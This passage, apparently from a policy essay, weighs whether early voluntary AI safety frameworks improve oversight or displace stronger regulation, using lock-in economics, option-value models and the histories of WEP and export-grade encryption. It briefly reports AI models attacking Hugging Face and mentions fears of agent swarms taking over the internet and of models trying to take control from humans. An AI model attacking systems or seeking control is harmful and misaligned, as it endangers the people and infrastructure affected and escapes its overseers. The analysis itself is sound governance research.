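Correcting harms after they occur works only if society can recover and someone can pay for the damage. Ball concedes that this is a problem for bioterrorism, since suing a terrorist who caused a pandemic would accomplish little. Suing the developer might not help much either, because a court cannot collect more than the company owns.

Cyberattacks could pose a similar problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within six to 12 months such a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, as Boak reported. His company has a stake in how AI is regulated.

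Advocates of waiting usually allow narrow exceptions. Bryan and Teodoridis would restrict developers in advance only for harms that are "specific, foreseeable, and preventable." The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes Thierer's exception as one for concrete, near-term threats. Ball gives the example of quantum computing. Experts know that a large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so it makes sense to replace that encryption before anyone builds one. He puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in a similar category, though the dangers are less precisely defined, and favors early work on defenses such as monitoring for outbreaks.

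These exceptions cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are among the main concerns of AI safety frameworks, so a skeptic who accepts the exceptions has less reason to oppose early testing for those dangers. Testing is also how people find out whether a harm has become foreseeable. The skeptics' argument is stronger against rules for vaguer dangers, such as a future loss of control over AI, where it is harder to say what a developer should do.

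Ball also replies that acting on a wrong guess can itself do lasting damage. He would bet his own money on a view of the future that he holds with 60 or 70 percent confidence, but he wants more confidence before imposing a policy on everyone. This is reasonable when acting unnecessarily and failing to act when needed are about equally bad. But if acting unnecessarily means an unneeded report and failing to act means a pandemic, much lower confidence could justify acting.

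Ball's change of mind about California's bills shows how waiting can work. Within about a month of the final amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and Ball concluded that serious risks might be close. He says the delay did little harm, since no catastrophe occurred that the earlier bill would have prevented. But a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare disasters, and California needed about another year to pass SB 53. Anyone who plans to regulate at the last responsible moment has to allow for the time it takes to pass a law, and for a warning that might come later than o1-preview did.

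## The case that weak early frameworks keep out stronger ones

Some of the sharpest critics of early safety frameworks want stricter oversight. They fear that a weak rule will reassure people and take the place of one that would have worked. The argument began in 2023, when Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy" was the only published framework.

### Frameworks compared with older risk management

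Siméon Campos of SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, made a detailed critique that year. Campos had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and was helping European and international bodies write standards for AI. In the industries Campos studied, a company has to show that its risks are below a defined acceptable level, and it fails if it doesn't understand its product well enough to do so.

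The usual procedure starts with a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. The company then searches systematically for risks, estimates them, reduces any that exceed the limit, keeps checking, and reports to the people exposed. Campos compared the AI policies with ISO 31000, a generic guide to this procedure from the International Organization for Standardization. This was an undemanding comparison, since he says experts from other industries consider ISO's risk standards for AI very weak.

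Campos's main complaint was that the AI policies skipped the first step, which is to state how much risk is acceptable. METR's proposal gave the example of a model that could help most people with a life sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as well as specialists with PhDs could without a model. Campos asked why the threshold was "most." The danger might already be unacceptable if a tenth of them could do it, and without a stated limit nobody can tell. American nuclear regulators do state a limit, a calculated core-damage frequency of once in 10,000 years for a reactor design.

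Anthropic's policy also called some dangers "unlikely" without giving a probability. If one of them happened, outsiders could not tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

Campos found two other serious faults. The policies had no systematic way to look for unforeseen dangers, although nuclear accidents have often surprised engineers. METR's proposal allowed an escape clause. Campos thought this would cancel the commitment because every AI company considers itself more responsible than its rivals.

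Supporters said that the early frameworks were first versions and would improve. Campos asked for evidence that any industry had improved in this way over five years. Aviation had become safer over decades, and it had learned from crashes. This directly challenges Karnofsky's "minimum viable product," which assumes that companies can improve their rules quickly without first learning from a disaster.

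Supplying the missing numbers is harder than the critique suggests. Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers how likely a model at Anthropic's next danger level was to cause human extinction in a given year. Their estimates were well above 1 percent and went as high as 5 percent. Such figures are opinions, and a company could pick the experts whose opinions it liked. Campos replied that nuclear engineers also had little data on failures in the 1970s and became more careful by making estimates anyway. He wanted an independent body to select the experts to prevent companies from doing so themselves.

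Two years later most of the numbers were still missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Campos is a coauthor and helped design the scheme that the criteria follow, so the low scores partly reflect his critique. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the companies' thresholds as ad hoc.

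The detailed scores help to distinguish ignorance from reluctance. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 75 percent on governance, which includes audits and board oversight, but only 39 percent on risk analysis. Nobody in the industry is good at risk analysis yet, so companies may need practice, as Karnofsky argues. But auditors and risk officers are familiar from other industries, so scientific uncertainty is a poor excuse for weak governance. The median company still scored only 20 percent on governance, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

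A weak framework can be harmless if nothing better would have existed without it, so critics have to explain how it displaces a stronger one. They have suggested four ways this could happen: the weak framework can shape the law, reduce the demand for regulation, absorb talent and money, or become a national rule that states may not exceed.

### The first draft becomes the reference point

Officials who have to regulate an unfamiliar technology look for an existing text to start from. The California and New York laws started from company frameworks and, according to Williams and Freund, so did the EU's rules. Anyone who wants a stricter law then has to use technical details to explain why the industry's version is inadequate.

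Campos expected policymakers to have trouble telling an ambitious framework from a weak one, because neither would state how much risk remained. He also expected companies to promote the weak one. Akash Wasil, another critic in 2023, feared that policymakers would get a "misleadingly positive impression."

A law that makes companies follow their own safety frameworks cannot enforce much if those frameworks are vague. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so the standard could slip as the whole industry becomes less careful.

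A starting text can also make a law stronger than it would otherwise have been. Karnofsky reports that the officials he encountered cared enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry. Without a text to start from, they might have required less.

### Visible commitments reduce the demand for regulation

Voluntary promises may satisfy people who would otherwise ask for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials learned about companies' voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. Frontier AI developers roughly meet that condition, since all of them adopted the 2024 Seoul summit commitments, which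 include having a safety framework.

Another pair of studies, reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019), points the other way. The studies found that when companies announce they are adopting a practice such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, public support for a law requiring it can rise, though the effect depends on people's politics.

The two results are compatible because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much tougher than the voluntary program, while Dana and Nadler asked about requiring what the companies already did. Safety frameworks might likewise increase support for a law that requires frameworks and reduce support for one that limits what companies can build. The American laws of 2025 are consistent with this pattern, but they are also consistent with the public never having wanted strict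 limits.

Companies may be aware that weak early frameworks can keep out stronger ones. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents an economic model in which a company that faces an active regulator restrains itself to forestall public rules. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Delay matters little if the voluntary measures work almost as well as a law would, but it could be very harmful if dangerous AI models arrive in the meantime.

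Anthropic's framework also reassured people who follow AI closely. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company. He thinks this helped them justify working there. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had relied on the company's promises. Karnofsky replied to similar complaints that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what, or of important plans that depended on those promises.

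### Talent and money follow the chosen approach

Habryka also argues that the frameworks took effort that could have gone into stricter regulation. In 2023, he and some others who worried about AI risk wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and ask for measures to slow it. Others preferred if-then commitments, which a policymaker could accept without believing that the danger had arrived. Habryka estimates that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding moved into if-then commitments. Much of it went to METR and Apollo Research, whose tests for dangerous capabilities could serve as the "if" condition. In 2026 he called this a huge waste of resources.

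METR's founder, Beth Barnes, disputed Habryka's account of her organization. She said that only two or three of its current employees had worked full time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another participant listed 14 people at METR with long ties to AI safety, and Barnes conceded that her wording had been too strong. But several of the 14 had been students or had worked on policy or grants. The disagreement was partly about whom to count, since Barnes was counting technical researchers and Habryka puts more value on generalists and people who can communicate.

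Karnofsky disputed the larger claim. He said that interest in testing models came before if-then commitments and always attracted more resources than they did, and that testing has other uses. Habryka had also suggested that most safety work at Anthropic revolved around its framework. After Karnofsky objected, Habryka lowered his estimate to 15 or 20 percent of the work there.

These figures are impressions, and neither side produced hiring or grant records. The figures make it plausible that frameworks absorbed a lot of effort in a small field. It is much less certain that the same people would have won stricter laws, because persuading legislators and testing models take different skills.

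### A weak national law can become a ceiling

Preemption can block stronger rules outright. Some national laws set a floor, which states may exceed. Others, like the weak early federal rules on tobacco, set a ceiling, so states can no longer enforce stricter laws. A ceiling can add protection in most states while reducing it in the few that had gone further.

Safety frameworks could make it easier for AI companies to get a national law that preempts stricter state rules. An industry that opposes all regulation has little to offer in exchange for preemption, but companies with published frameworks can offer to support making them compulsory nationwide. They would give up little, because they already do most of what the law would require. Legislators may sincerely see such a law as progress if there was no national law before.

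The advantages of a ceiling are that companies have only one set of rules to follow and that one or two large states no longer set policy for the whole country, as Thierer complained they did. How much protection it removes depends on what the states would otherwise have done. If they would have passed nothing, the ceiling makes no difference at first, but it prevents them from responding to a danger that appears later. A weak law with preemption can therefore leave people less safe than no national law.

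### Hubinger's defense and his later view

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's first framework, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants to pause AI development must have some idea of when the pause should end, and that a framework can specify this in advance. A company would stop building more capable models when a test showed a certain level of ability, and resume once it met certain safety targets.

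Hubinger acknowledged that early frameworks would have a large gap, because nobody knew how to show that a model capable of taking control from humans would not try to. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called Anthropic's framework an "IOU" on the most important questions. Hubinger hoped governments would turn the companies' commitments into binding law while researchers learned how models work internally. Governments could then require a company to demonstrate that understanding before going further. He presented this as one way things could go well, not as a prediction.

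Hubinger expected companies to agree to early commitments fairly easily because the strictest terms would apply only to future models. He also thought early successes would give supporters more influence, just as presidents who get laws through Congress tend to find later ones easier to pass. If he is right, even a weak framework can help bring about a stronger one. But neither he nor Paul Christiano, another supporter, thought companies' promises were enough. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation.

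One person who replied to Campos identified what may be the main disagreement, which is how many chances legislators will have to improve a weak first law. This person agreed that the frameworks were insufficient but expected many more opportunities to regulate as AI became more important to the economy, in which case a poor first law would do limited harm. Campos thought there might be too little time to correct a weak law before models became dangerous, and a poor law could be disastrous if legislators have only one chance.

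By 2026 Hubinger said people should give his 2023 plan less weight, and Mowshowitz welcomed the concession. The plan depended on governments turning the frameworks into regulation, which Hubinger now considered extremely unlikely. Karnofsky judges that no government has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. The EU's code of practice may be a partial exception, since developers who sign it agree to proceed only if they determine the risks are acceptable.

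### Whether there was anything to displace

Karnofsky and Habryka draw opposite lessons from this. Karnofsky says political will to slow AI for safety fell well short of what he had hoped, but he considers this worse news for people who wanted an immediate pause. He saw some interest in rules based on testing and roughly none in rules meant to slow AI at once. If he is right, the alternative to weak frameworks was to have none.

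Habryka replied that he had never thought a sudden pause was feasible in 2023. He had in mind measures such as liability for harm, which was part of California's SB 1047, and a halt to building data centers, which Senator Bernie Sanders and others have advocated. Karnofsky thought it was unfair to compare a broad range of policies with one specific approach.

SB 1047 is mixed evidence. California's legislature passed it, so there was some support for strict rules. But the governor vetoed it, and the bill also required developers to write and follow safety protocols much like the companies' frameworks, so it partly supports Karnofsky's approach.

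The claim that the alternative was nothing also assumes that political will is fixed, but companies help to shape it. If they tell legislators that voluntary measures are adequate, legislators may see less need for compulsory ones. The frameworks could then be part of the reason demand for regulation is weak.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

If strict rules failed because legislators lacked interest, they would have failed without the frameworks too. But if the frameworks kept strict rules out, support for those rules should be higher where people do not know about the frameworks or no longer trust them.

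Researchers could test this by repeating the environmental experiments with AI. They would tell a randomly chosen group of voters and officials that nearly all leading developers have safety frameworks, and tell another group nothing. Both groups would then give their views on a law requiring frameworks and on a law limiting what developers may build. If displacement occurs, the people who heard about the frameworks should support the limits less than the other group.

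Legislative records would show more about actual decisions. They would support displacement if a bill's sponsors cited the companies' commitments as their reason for removing a strict provision, or if undecided legislators cited them as their reason for voting against the bill. If strict bills fared just as badly where legislators had never heard of the commitments, a lack of political will would be the better explanation.

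Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is a rough natural experiment. If the commitment had been keeping out stronger rules, officials who had relied on it should have become more interested in binding limits afterward. But in the following months Anthropic announced Mythos and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and either event could also have increased their interest.

Laws on different dangers can also be compared. The main companies' frameworks concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, so if frameworks displace laws, laws should be more ambitious on subjects the frameworks leave out, such as chatbots' effects on children. But such a difference could have another cause, because parents can already see harm to children, while a pandemic caused with AI's help remains hypothetical.

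Preemption is easier to study because anyone can compare a national law with the state laws it overrides. Estimating what the states would have passed later is harder.

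## How lock-in works and when learning outweighs it

Supporters and opponents of early frameworks both assume that a first choice can outlast the reasons for making it. Economists have modeled how this happens, mostly for competing technologies. Related models show when choosing early can still be worthwhile.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for the left or the right side of the road. At first they use both. Once far more drivers happen to be on one side, that side becomes the safer one to join, and soon everyone drives there.

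W. Brian Arthur, then an economist at Stanford University, published the developed model six years later in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Both technologies gain value with every user, for example because experience leads to better versions.

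Suppose, for illustration, that people who prefer A get 10 + 0.5n from A and 6 + 0.5n from B, where n is the number of people already using that option. With no other users, they choose A, which gives them 4 more than B. But if B has nine more users than A, those users add 4.5 to B's value, which is enough to outweigh A's advantage. These people switch to B once it leads by more than eight users. The values are reversed for people who prefer B, so they switch to A once A leads by more than eight.

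Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. On average, it takes 81 arrivals for one option to get nine ahead. After that, both types choose the leader, so its lead grows with every arrival. Someone who knew everybody's preferences could predict that one option would take over, but not which one. A head start of four users would raise A's chance of winning from 50 to 72 percent.

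Undoing the result also costs more later, when A's lead is larger. A subsidy of 1 for each new user of B is enough to win back the people who naturally prefer B when A leads by nine, but the subsidy has to exceed 46 when A leads by 100.

Safety frameworks have some of the same properties. If many companies use the same tests, outside evaluators only have to learn one method and can compare the results. But the model works best with many adopters, and only about a dozen companies had frameworks by early 2026. If 12 companies chose independently with the values above, the chance of either option ever getting nine ahead would be only about 1 percent. If each user added 4 to an option's value instead of 0.5, a lead of two would be enough for lock-in.

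Lock-in among so few companies therefore depends on how much they gain by matching each other. The gain is probably modest for voluntary policies, since a company can run its own tests whatever its rivals do. It is larger for a technical standard, and a law can require all companies to match. Companies also don't choose independently, since many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Such copying can give one framework a large lead without any luck.

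### Which persistent errors are avoidable

In the example above, neither option is better overall. Arthur also gives a case in which users adopt the worse one. The first user gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and would be better for everyone if it had more than 30 users. Everyone chooses A because nobody wants to be the first to use B.

Two economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that writers on this subject treat three different situations as one. They call them degrees of path dependence:

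- **First degree:** an early choice persists and does no harm. A child parts their hair on the left and still does so as an adult.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this at the time. People regret it, though they decided sensibly with the information they had.
- **Third degree:** people make or keep an inferior choice even though a better one is feasible and someone knows about it, or could find out. Only this is an avoidable error.

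A better option is feasible in this sense only if its benefits exceed the cost of switching. Otherwise, Liebowitz and Margolis would see nothing inefficient in keeping a poor rule. By this definition, many cases that people call lock-in are not avoidable errors.

Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable errors are rare in markets, because someone can usually profit by correcting them. In Arthur's second case, a company that owned B could sell it cheaply to the first users and recover the loss from later ones. They also describe the home video market, where Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975. The rival VHS format reached American shops in the summer of 1977, with four hours of recording time to Betamax's two, and within months it was selling better. By mid-1979 VHS was ahead by more than two to one, so Betamax's lead of about two years had not locked buyers in.

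One case cannot show that avoidable errors are rare, and the most famous supposed example, the QWERTY keyboard, is still disputed. Avoidable errors also seem rare partly because of how they are defined. If the cost of organizing a switch counts against the better option, it is hard to prove that any surviving error was avoidable.

The distinction is still useful for AI because critics of early frameworks worry about different kinds of errors. Advocates of waiting mostly fear unforeseeable ones, such as the omission of large language models from the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI law. More time can help with those errors, but it would do little about the missing risk limits that Siméon Campos criticized, because other industries already set such limits.

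### Why political institutions are stickier than markets

The political scientist Paul Pierson accepts that markets can correct some of their own errors, but he doubts that politics can do so as effectively. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000), he points out that nobody can patent a public institution or raise venture capital to build a better one and keep the profits.

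Institutions also have the features that make technologies prone to lock-in. They are expensive to set up, people get better at working with them, and they are more useful when others follow the same rules. People also tend to back whichever arrangement they expect to become standard. A company that has trained its staff to write one kind of risk report has a reason to prefer that kind, even if another would be more informative.

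Pierson adds four features of politics that reinforce early choices. Political action usually requires many people to move together, so being the first to abandon an arrangement is risky. Laws bind even people who dislike them, whereas an unhappy customer can shop elsewhere. Those who gain authority can use it to change the rules and gain more of it. Finally, politics has no equivalent of prices to show clearly what is working, and people tend to filter out information that conflicts with what they already believe.

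He then gives three reasons why it is hard to change course once an error is apparent.

One reason public policies can get locked in is that competition and learning are weak in government. An inefficient company may lose its customers to a better one, but a public agency rarely has a rival that can take over its work. Even when officials learn that a policy has failed, they may not know which part of it to blame.

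Politicians also have short time horizons. The drawbacks of reform usually come first and the benefits later, perhaps under a different government. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term finances. Stockman declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

Finally, many institutions are deliberately difficult to change. A party that expects to lose power may protect its policy from its successors, even if this also limits its own control. Such protection can be useful. Investors are more willing to build factories if the next government cannot easily seize them, and an AI safety law that every new administration could cancel might not persuade companies to invest in safeguards.

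Unlike markets, governments can order everyone to change at once. Pierson cites Britain's move to the metric system, but he considers it a modest example because switching was fairly easy for each person and the main problem was getting people to do it together. A national law could similarly move AI companies to a common format for risk reports. It would be harder to abolish an agency or remove an exemption that companies had built their business on.

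Pierson's argument applies less to a voluntary company policy, which a board can amend and competitors can improve on. But a stricter policy would burden people inside the company, while most of those it would benefit are outside. A company may therefore keep a flawed framework even when replacing it would do society much more good than harm, which would be an avoidable error by Liebowitz and Margolis's definition.

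### The value of keeping a choice open

If institutions are so hard to change, waiting may seem safer. The economic case for waiting comes from work on the environment, especially Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The economist Claude Henry developed the same idea that year.

Suppose a government could build a dam worth 100, but this would destroy a valley. The valley will turn out to be worth either nothing or 180, with equal probability, so its expected value is 90. Building now therefore has an expected gain of 10. If the government waits until it knows what the valley is worth, it can build only if the valley is worth nothing. This gives it a 50 percent chance of gaining 100, for an expected gain of 50. Waiting is better by 40, minus any loss from the delay.

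This extra value comes from keeping the choice open. Economists call it option value or, in environmental work, quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even a government that cared only about the average outcome should wait in this example.

Irreversibility can be a reason to postpone AI rules that would be hard to repeal, but it can also be a reason to act early. Pindyck explains in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy* that environmental policy involves both. A power company that buys equipment to cut pollution can't recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But damage to an ecosystem may also be permanent, which is a reason to act. Which reason is stronger depends on the case.

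Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, includes political inflexibility and unrecoverable spending among the reasons to wait. He reports that together they often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. This supports waiting, but the work is about the environment, and the balance could be different for a technology that might help someone start a pandemic.

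Waiting for better AI rules also has permanent effects. Nobody can later record the near misses from a year when no one collected incident reports. Companies also build products and gain influence in the meantime, which makes them harder to regulate, as the Collingridge dilemma implies. A government therefore has to compare what it would give up by waiting with what it would give up by adopting rules now.

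### Whether anyone learns by waiting

In the dam example, the government learns the valley's value as time passes, whether or not anyone builds. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning." If people could learn only by acting, waiting would keep the choice open but leave them no better informed.

Economists have had a similar disagreement about AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) conclude that society should adopt a transformative technology gradually while it learns about the risks. They also find that faster growth in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and increases with the technology's productivity.

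In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replies that this conclusion depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives over time, however little AI is used. Gans calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms become visible only as people use AI.

Gans's model has two periods and one planner, who decides how widely to use AI. If AI is harmful, wider use in the first period makes it more likely that the planner will find out. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it also does damage of 3 per period if it is harmful, and that the planner puts the chance of this at 40 percent. (These numbers are also just an illustration.)

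Full use in the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, because 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. But the planner learns from it whether AI is harmful, and withdraws AI if it is. There is a 60 percent chance that it isn't, in which case society gains 1 in the second period. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so the planner should adopt AI despite expecting a loss at first. If the planner could never withdraw AI, it would be best with these numbers not to adopt it at all.

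Gans finds that learning by doing favors faster adoption when adoption is reversible. When it is irreversible, a planner who was optimistic about AI should be more cautious, while one who was slightly pessimistic may want to try a little AI to learn more. Lab learning never gives the planner a reason to speed up, and it favors delay if adoption is irreversible and the planner would otherwise go ahead.

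Testing before release and learning from real use suit different harms. Researchers can test a drug before it goes on sale. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation and disruption to education as harms that are hard to assess without real use, because they depend on how people respond. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them.

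His model is about adopting AI, so it does not directly show when to adopt oversight. In one respect, though, the reasoning suits oversight better than it suits AI. Trying a reporting rule mostly takes staff time, and a government can drop the rule if it fails, whereas trying a dangerous AI model on the public could cause irreversible harm.

Frameworks also seem to need both kinds of learning. A company can find ambiguous wording in a draft threshold by testing it on older models, without putting the rule into force. It is less likely to find failures in day-to-day operation through such tests, such as the contractor gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters.

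### A two-period example

A small model of oversight can combine these ideas. All of its numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured them. A government can adopt a framework now, or it can wait one period and adopt one later. Its first draft has a 40 percent chance of being right. The framework's value depends on its quality:

| Framework in force | Value now | Value later |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 10 |
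| Flawed | 1 | 2 |
| None | 0 | Not applicable, since the government adopts one by then |

The later values are higher because AI will be more capable by then, so good oversight will matter more.

If the government waits, it gets nothing now. Research and debate then give it a 70 percent chance of finding the right design. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6.

If it adopts now and the draft is right, it gets 3 + 10 = 13. If the draft is flawed and stays in place, it gets 1 + 2 = 3. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, these average 7, so if nobody ever revises the framework, adopting now is slightly worse than waiting.

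Revision can reverse this result. Let r be the probability that using a flawed framework reveals the flaw. Let k be the revision cost, which includes political effort and lost reputation as well as money. Fixing the flaw raises the later value from 2 to 10, a gain of 8, so revision is worthwhile if k is below 8. Adopting now is then worth:

7 + 0.6r(8 − k)

The 0.6 appears because only a flawed draft needs fixing. Early adoption is better than waiting when this total exceeds 7.6, that is, when r(8 − k) is greater than 1.

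If use reveals 80 percent of flaws, early adoption is better as long as revision costs less than 6.75. The government could spend most of the gain on making the change and still be better off. If use reveals only 30 percent of flaws, the limit falls to about 4.7. If use reveals nothing, early adoption is worse even when revision is free, because the government never learns that it should revise.

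With these values, the dispute depends on r and k. Karnofsky's case for rough first versions assumes that companies will notice problems and can fix them easily. Thierer warns that companies defend rules they have paid to comply with, which would make k high. Someone who thinks developers will hide their failures expects r to be low, and could reasonably want to require companies to disclose more before relying on revision to improve the other rules.

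The values of r and k can also differ between faults in the same framework. The ambiguous threshold that Anthropic reworded was easy to notice and fix. A threshold that was slightly too high might produce no visible failure until someone misused a model, and even then it might be hard to tell whether the threshold was the cause.

People also disagree about how much the government would learn by waiting. If its chance of being right stayed at 40 percent, waiting would be worth 5.2, and adopting now would be better even if nobody ever revised the framework. Casper and his coauthors suggest something like this when they argue that companies without reporting duties may never produce the evidence. If waiting were certain to find the right design, it would be worth 10. Adopting early would then be better only if the revision cost were below 1.75, even if use revealed 80 percent of flaws.

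Critics of weak frameworks might object that a flawed one does net harm because it reassures people who would otherwise demand something better. Suppose its value now is −1 instead of 1. With r at 0.8, early adoption would then be worthwhile only up to a revision cost of 4.25. With r at 0.3, it would not be worthwhile even if the revision cost were zero.

### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out the possibility that a catastrophe happens before anyone fixes a flawed framework. That possibility can favor acting early, because even a poor framework may prevent some disasters. If having any framework reduced the chance of a loss of 100 by one percentage point, the reduction would be worth 1, more than the 0.6 advantage of waiting when nobody learns from use. But a flawed framework could increase the danger if a company trusted a bad test and released a model it would otherwise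 have held back.

The technology also stays the same in the example, so the right design remains right. In practice, AI changes while people are learning how to govern it. A government that waited for the right rule could end up with one suited to last year's models, and one that adopted early might have to repeat the work of revising its rule. Rapid change makes any particular draft less valuable and easy revision more valuable.

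Finally, k is fixed in the example, but the first draft can change who has power over the second. A framework that gives outside evaluators access to companies' records may create a group that can find flaws and argue for fixing them. One that lets the largest developers define their own tests may strengthen the companies with the most to lose from a stricter version. Gans likewise leaves concentration of power out of his model, and he doubts that learning about a technology can do much to guide policy on it. The value of k also changes during a delay if the industry's influence grows, as Callander expects.

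## What flawed technical standards show about how long errors last

In the two-period example, the choice between adopting early and waiting depends heavily on the revision cost, which nobody has measured for AI rules. Older technical standards provide rough evidence instead. If people keep using a standard for years after they know it is flawed and could replace it, the revision cost is probably high for someone.

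### The first Wi-Fi encryption

Anyone nearby with a radio can listen to a wireless network. The first Wi-Fi standard, which the engineering association IEEE published in 1997, therefore included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy, or WEP. WEP was meant to make a wireless network as private as a cable, but that goal was too vague to help engineers check the design.

All the devices on a WEP network shared one secret key. To avoid encrypting two packets the same way, WEP combined the key with a number that was supposed to change with each packet. But the number was only 24 bits long, which allows about 16.8 million values. A device that picked values at random would probably repeat one within about 4,800 packets, and an eavesdropper could compare the two packets to work out what they contained.

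Researchers began reporting weaknesses in WEP in March 2000, according to a timeline in the lecture slides *WEP security*. In January 2001, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner's *Intercepting Mobile Communications* described several practical attacks and traced them to the misuse of standard cryptographic methods. That August, other cryptographers showed how to recover the secret key from several million packets. Within a week, another team had made the attack work, and a few hours of listening to network traffic could provide enough data.

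Manufacturers had already sold millions of devices with WEP built into the hardware, so IEEE's engineers designed a patch, called TKIP, that wrapped new protections around WEP and could run on the old devices after a software update. They also designed a stronger method for new equipment. eWeek reports that by June 2003 IEEE was recommending a move to WPA, the commercial name for the improved security. This was about two and a half years after the January 2001 attacks.

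Users took longer to replace WEP. The American retailer TJX decided to do so in September 2005 and finished in mid-January 2007, just as it announced that intruders had stolen customer data. The breach affected an estimated 45 million payment cards, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Report of Findings #2007-389* (2007). Datamation's *WLAN Security Blamed for TJX Payment Card Breach* quotes the Canadian regulators' conclusion that TJX had not switched "within a reasonable period of time."

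The payment card industry eventually required the newer security on new wireless systems from March 31, 2009, and on existing ones by June 30, 2010, according to Proskauer's *WEP vs WPA What You Need to Know* (2009). Shops that take cards are bound by contract to follow these rules, so they could not put off the expense indefinitely.

WEP remained in the text of the standard much longer. The amendment that introduced its replacements kept a definition of WEP "for backward compatibility" (IEEE, 2004). *Watch Out! It's Now Obsolete* (Carpenter, 2020) describes a 2018 meeting at which the group maintaining the standard considered deleting WEP. Most of the support was for keeping it, because some products still used it. In November 2022, *WEP removal* (Malinen, 2022) proposed deleting WEP as a separate method but keeping part of its text, because the definition of TKIP, the patch for WEP, relied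 on it.

In *Wi-Fi Deployment in Dublin*, Malone, Murphy and Duffy surveyed a suburb in August 2022 and found WEP on only 22 of 13,570 networks, or 0.16 percent. In 2002 they had found 21 networks in the same area, of which three used WEP and the rest had no encryption. This small sample suggests that many early owners had not turned on any safeguard, so they were not choosing between a weak one and a strong one.

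### Weakened encryption that outlasted its law

In the 1990s the US government limited the strength of encryption in products that American companies sold abroad. Software makers complied by adding weaker "export-grade" modes. A browser and a web server agree on a mode when they connect, so the same server could use strong encryption with some browsers and weak encryption with others.

The weak modes became part of the protocols that protect web traffic and were still in TLS 1.0, standardized in 1999 (Adrian, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, 2016). According to Heninger's *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, the government relaxed the rules for mass-market and open-source software in 2000, but many servers kept supporting the weak modes.

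Engineers knew from the start that these modes were weak, because the government wanted its code breakers to be able to defeat them. But modern browsers generally did not request the weak modes, so leaving them in servers seemed harmless. In 2015, researchers found ways to force users' connections into these modes, even though the users had never chosen them.

The first attack, FREAK, became public on March 3, 2015. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server asked the server for a weak key, and many browsers accepted it because of bugs. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues found such bugs, which had gone unnoticed for years, by systematically testing open-source security software (*A Messy State of the Union*, 2015). Breaking a server's weak key cost about $100, according to Threatpost (2016).

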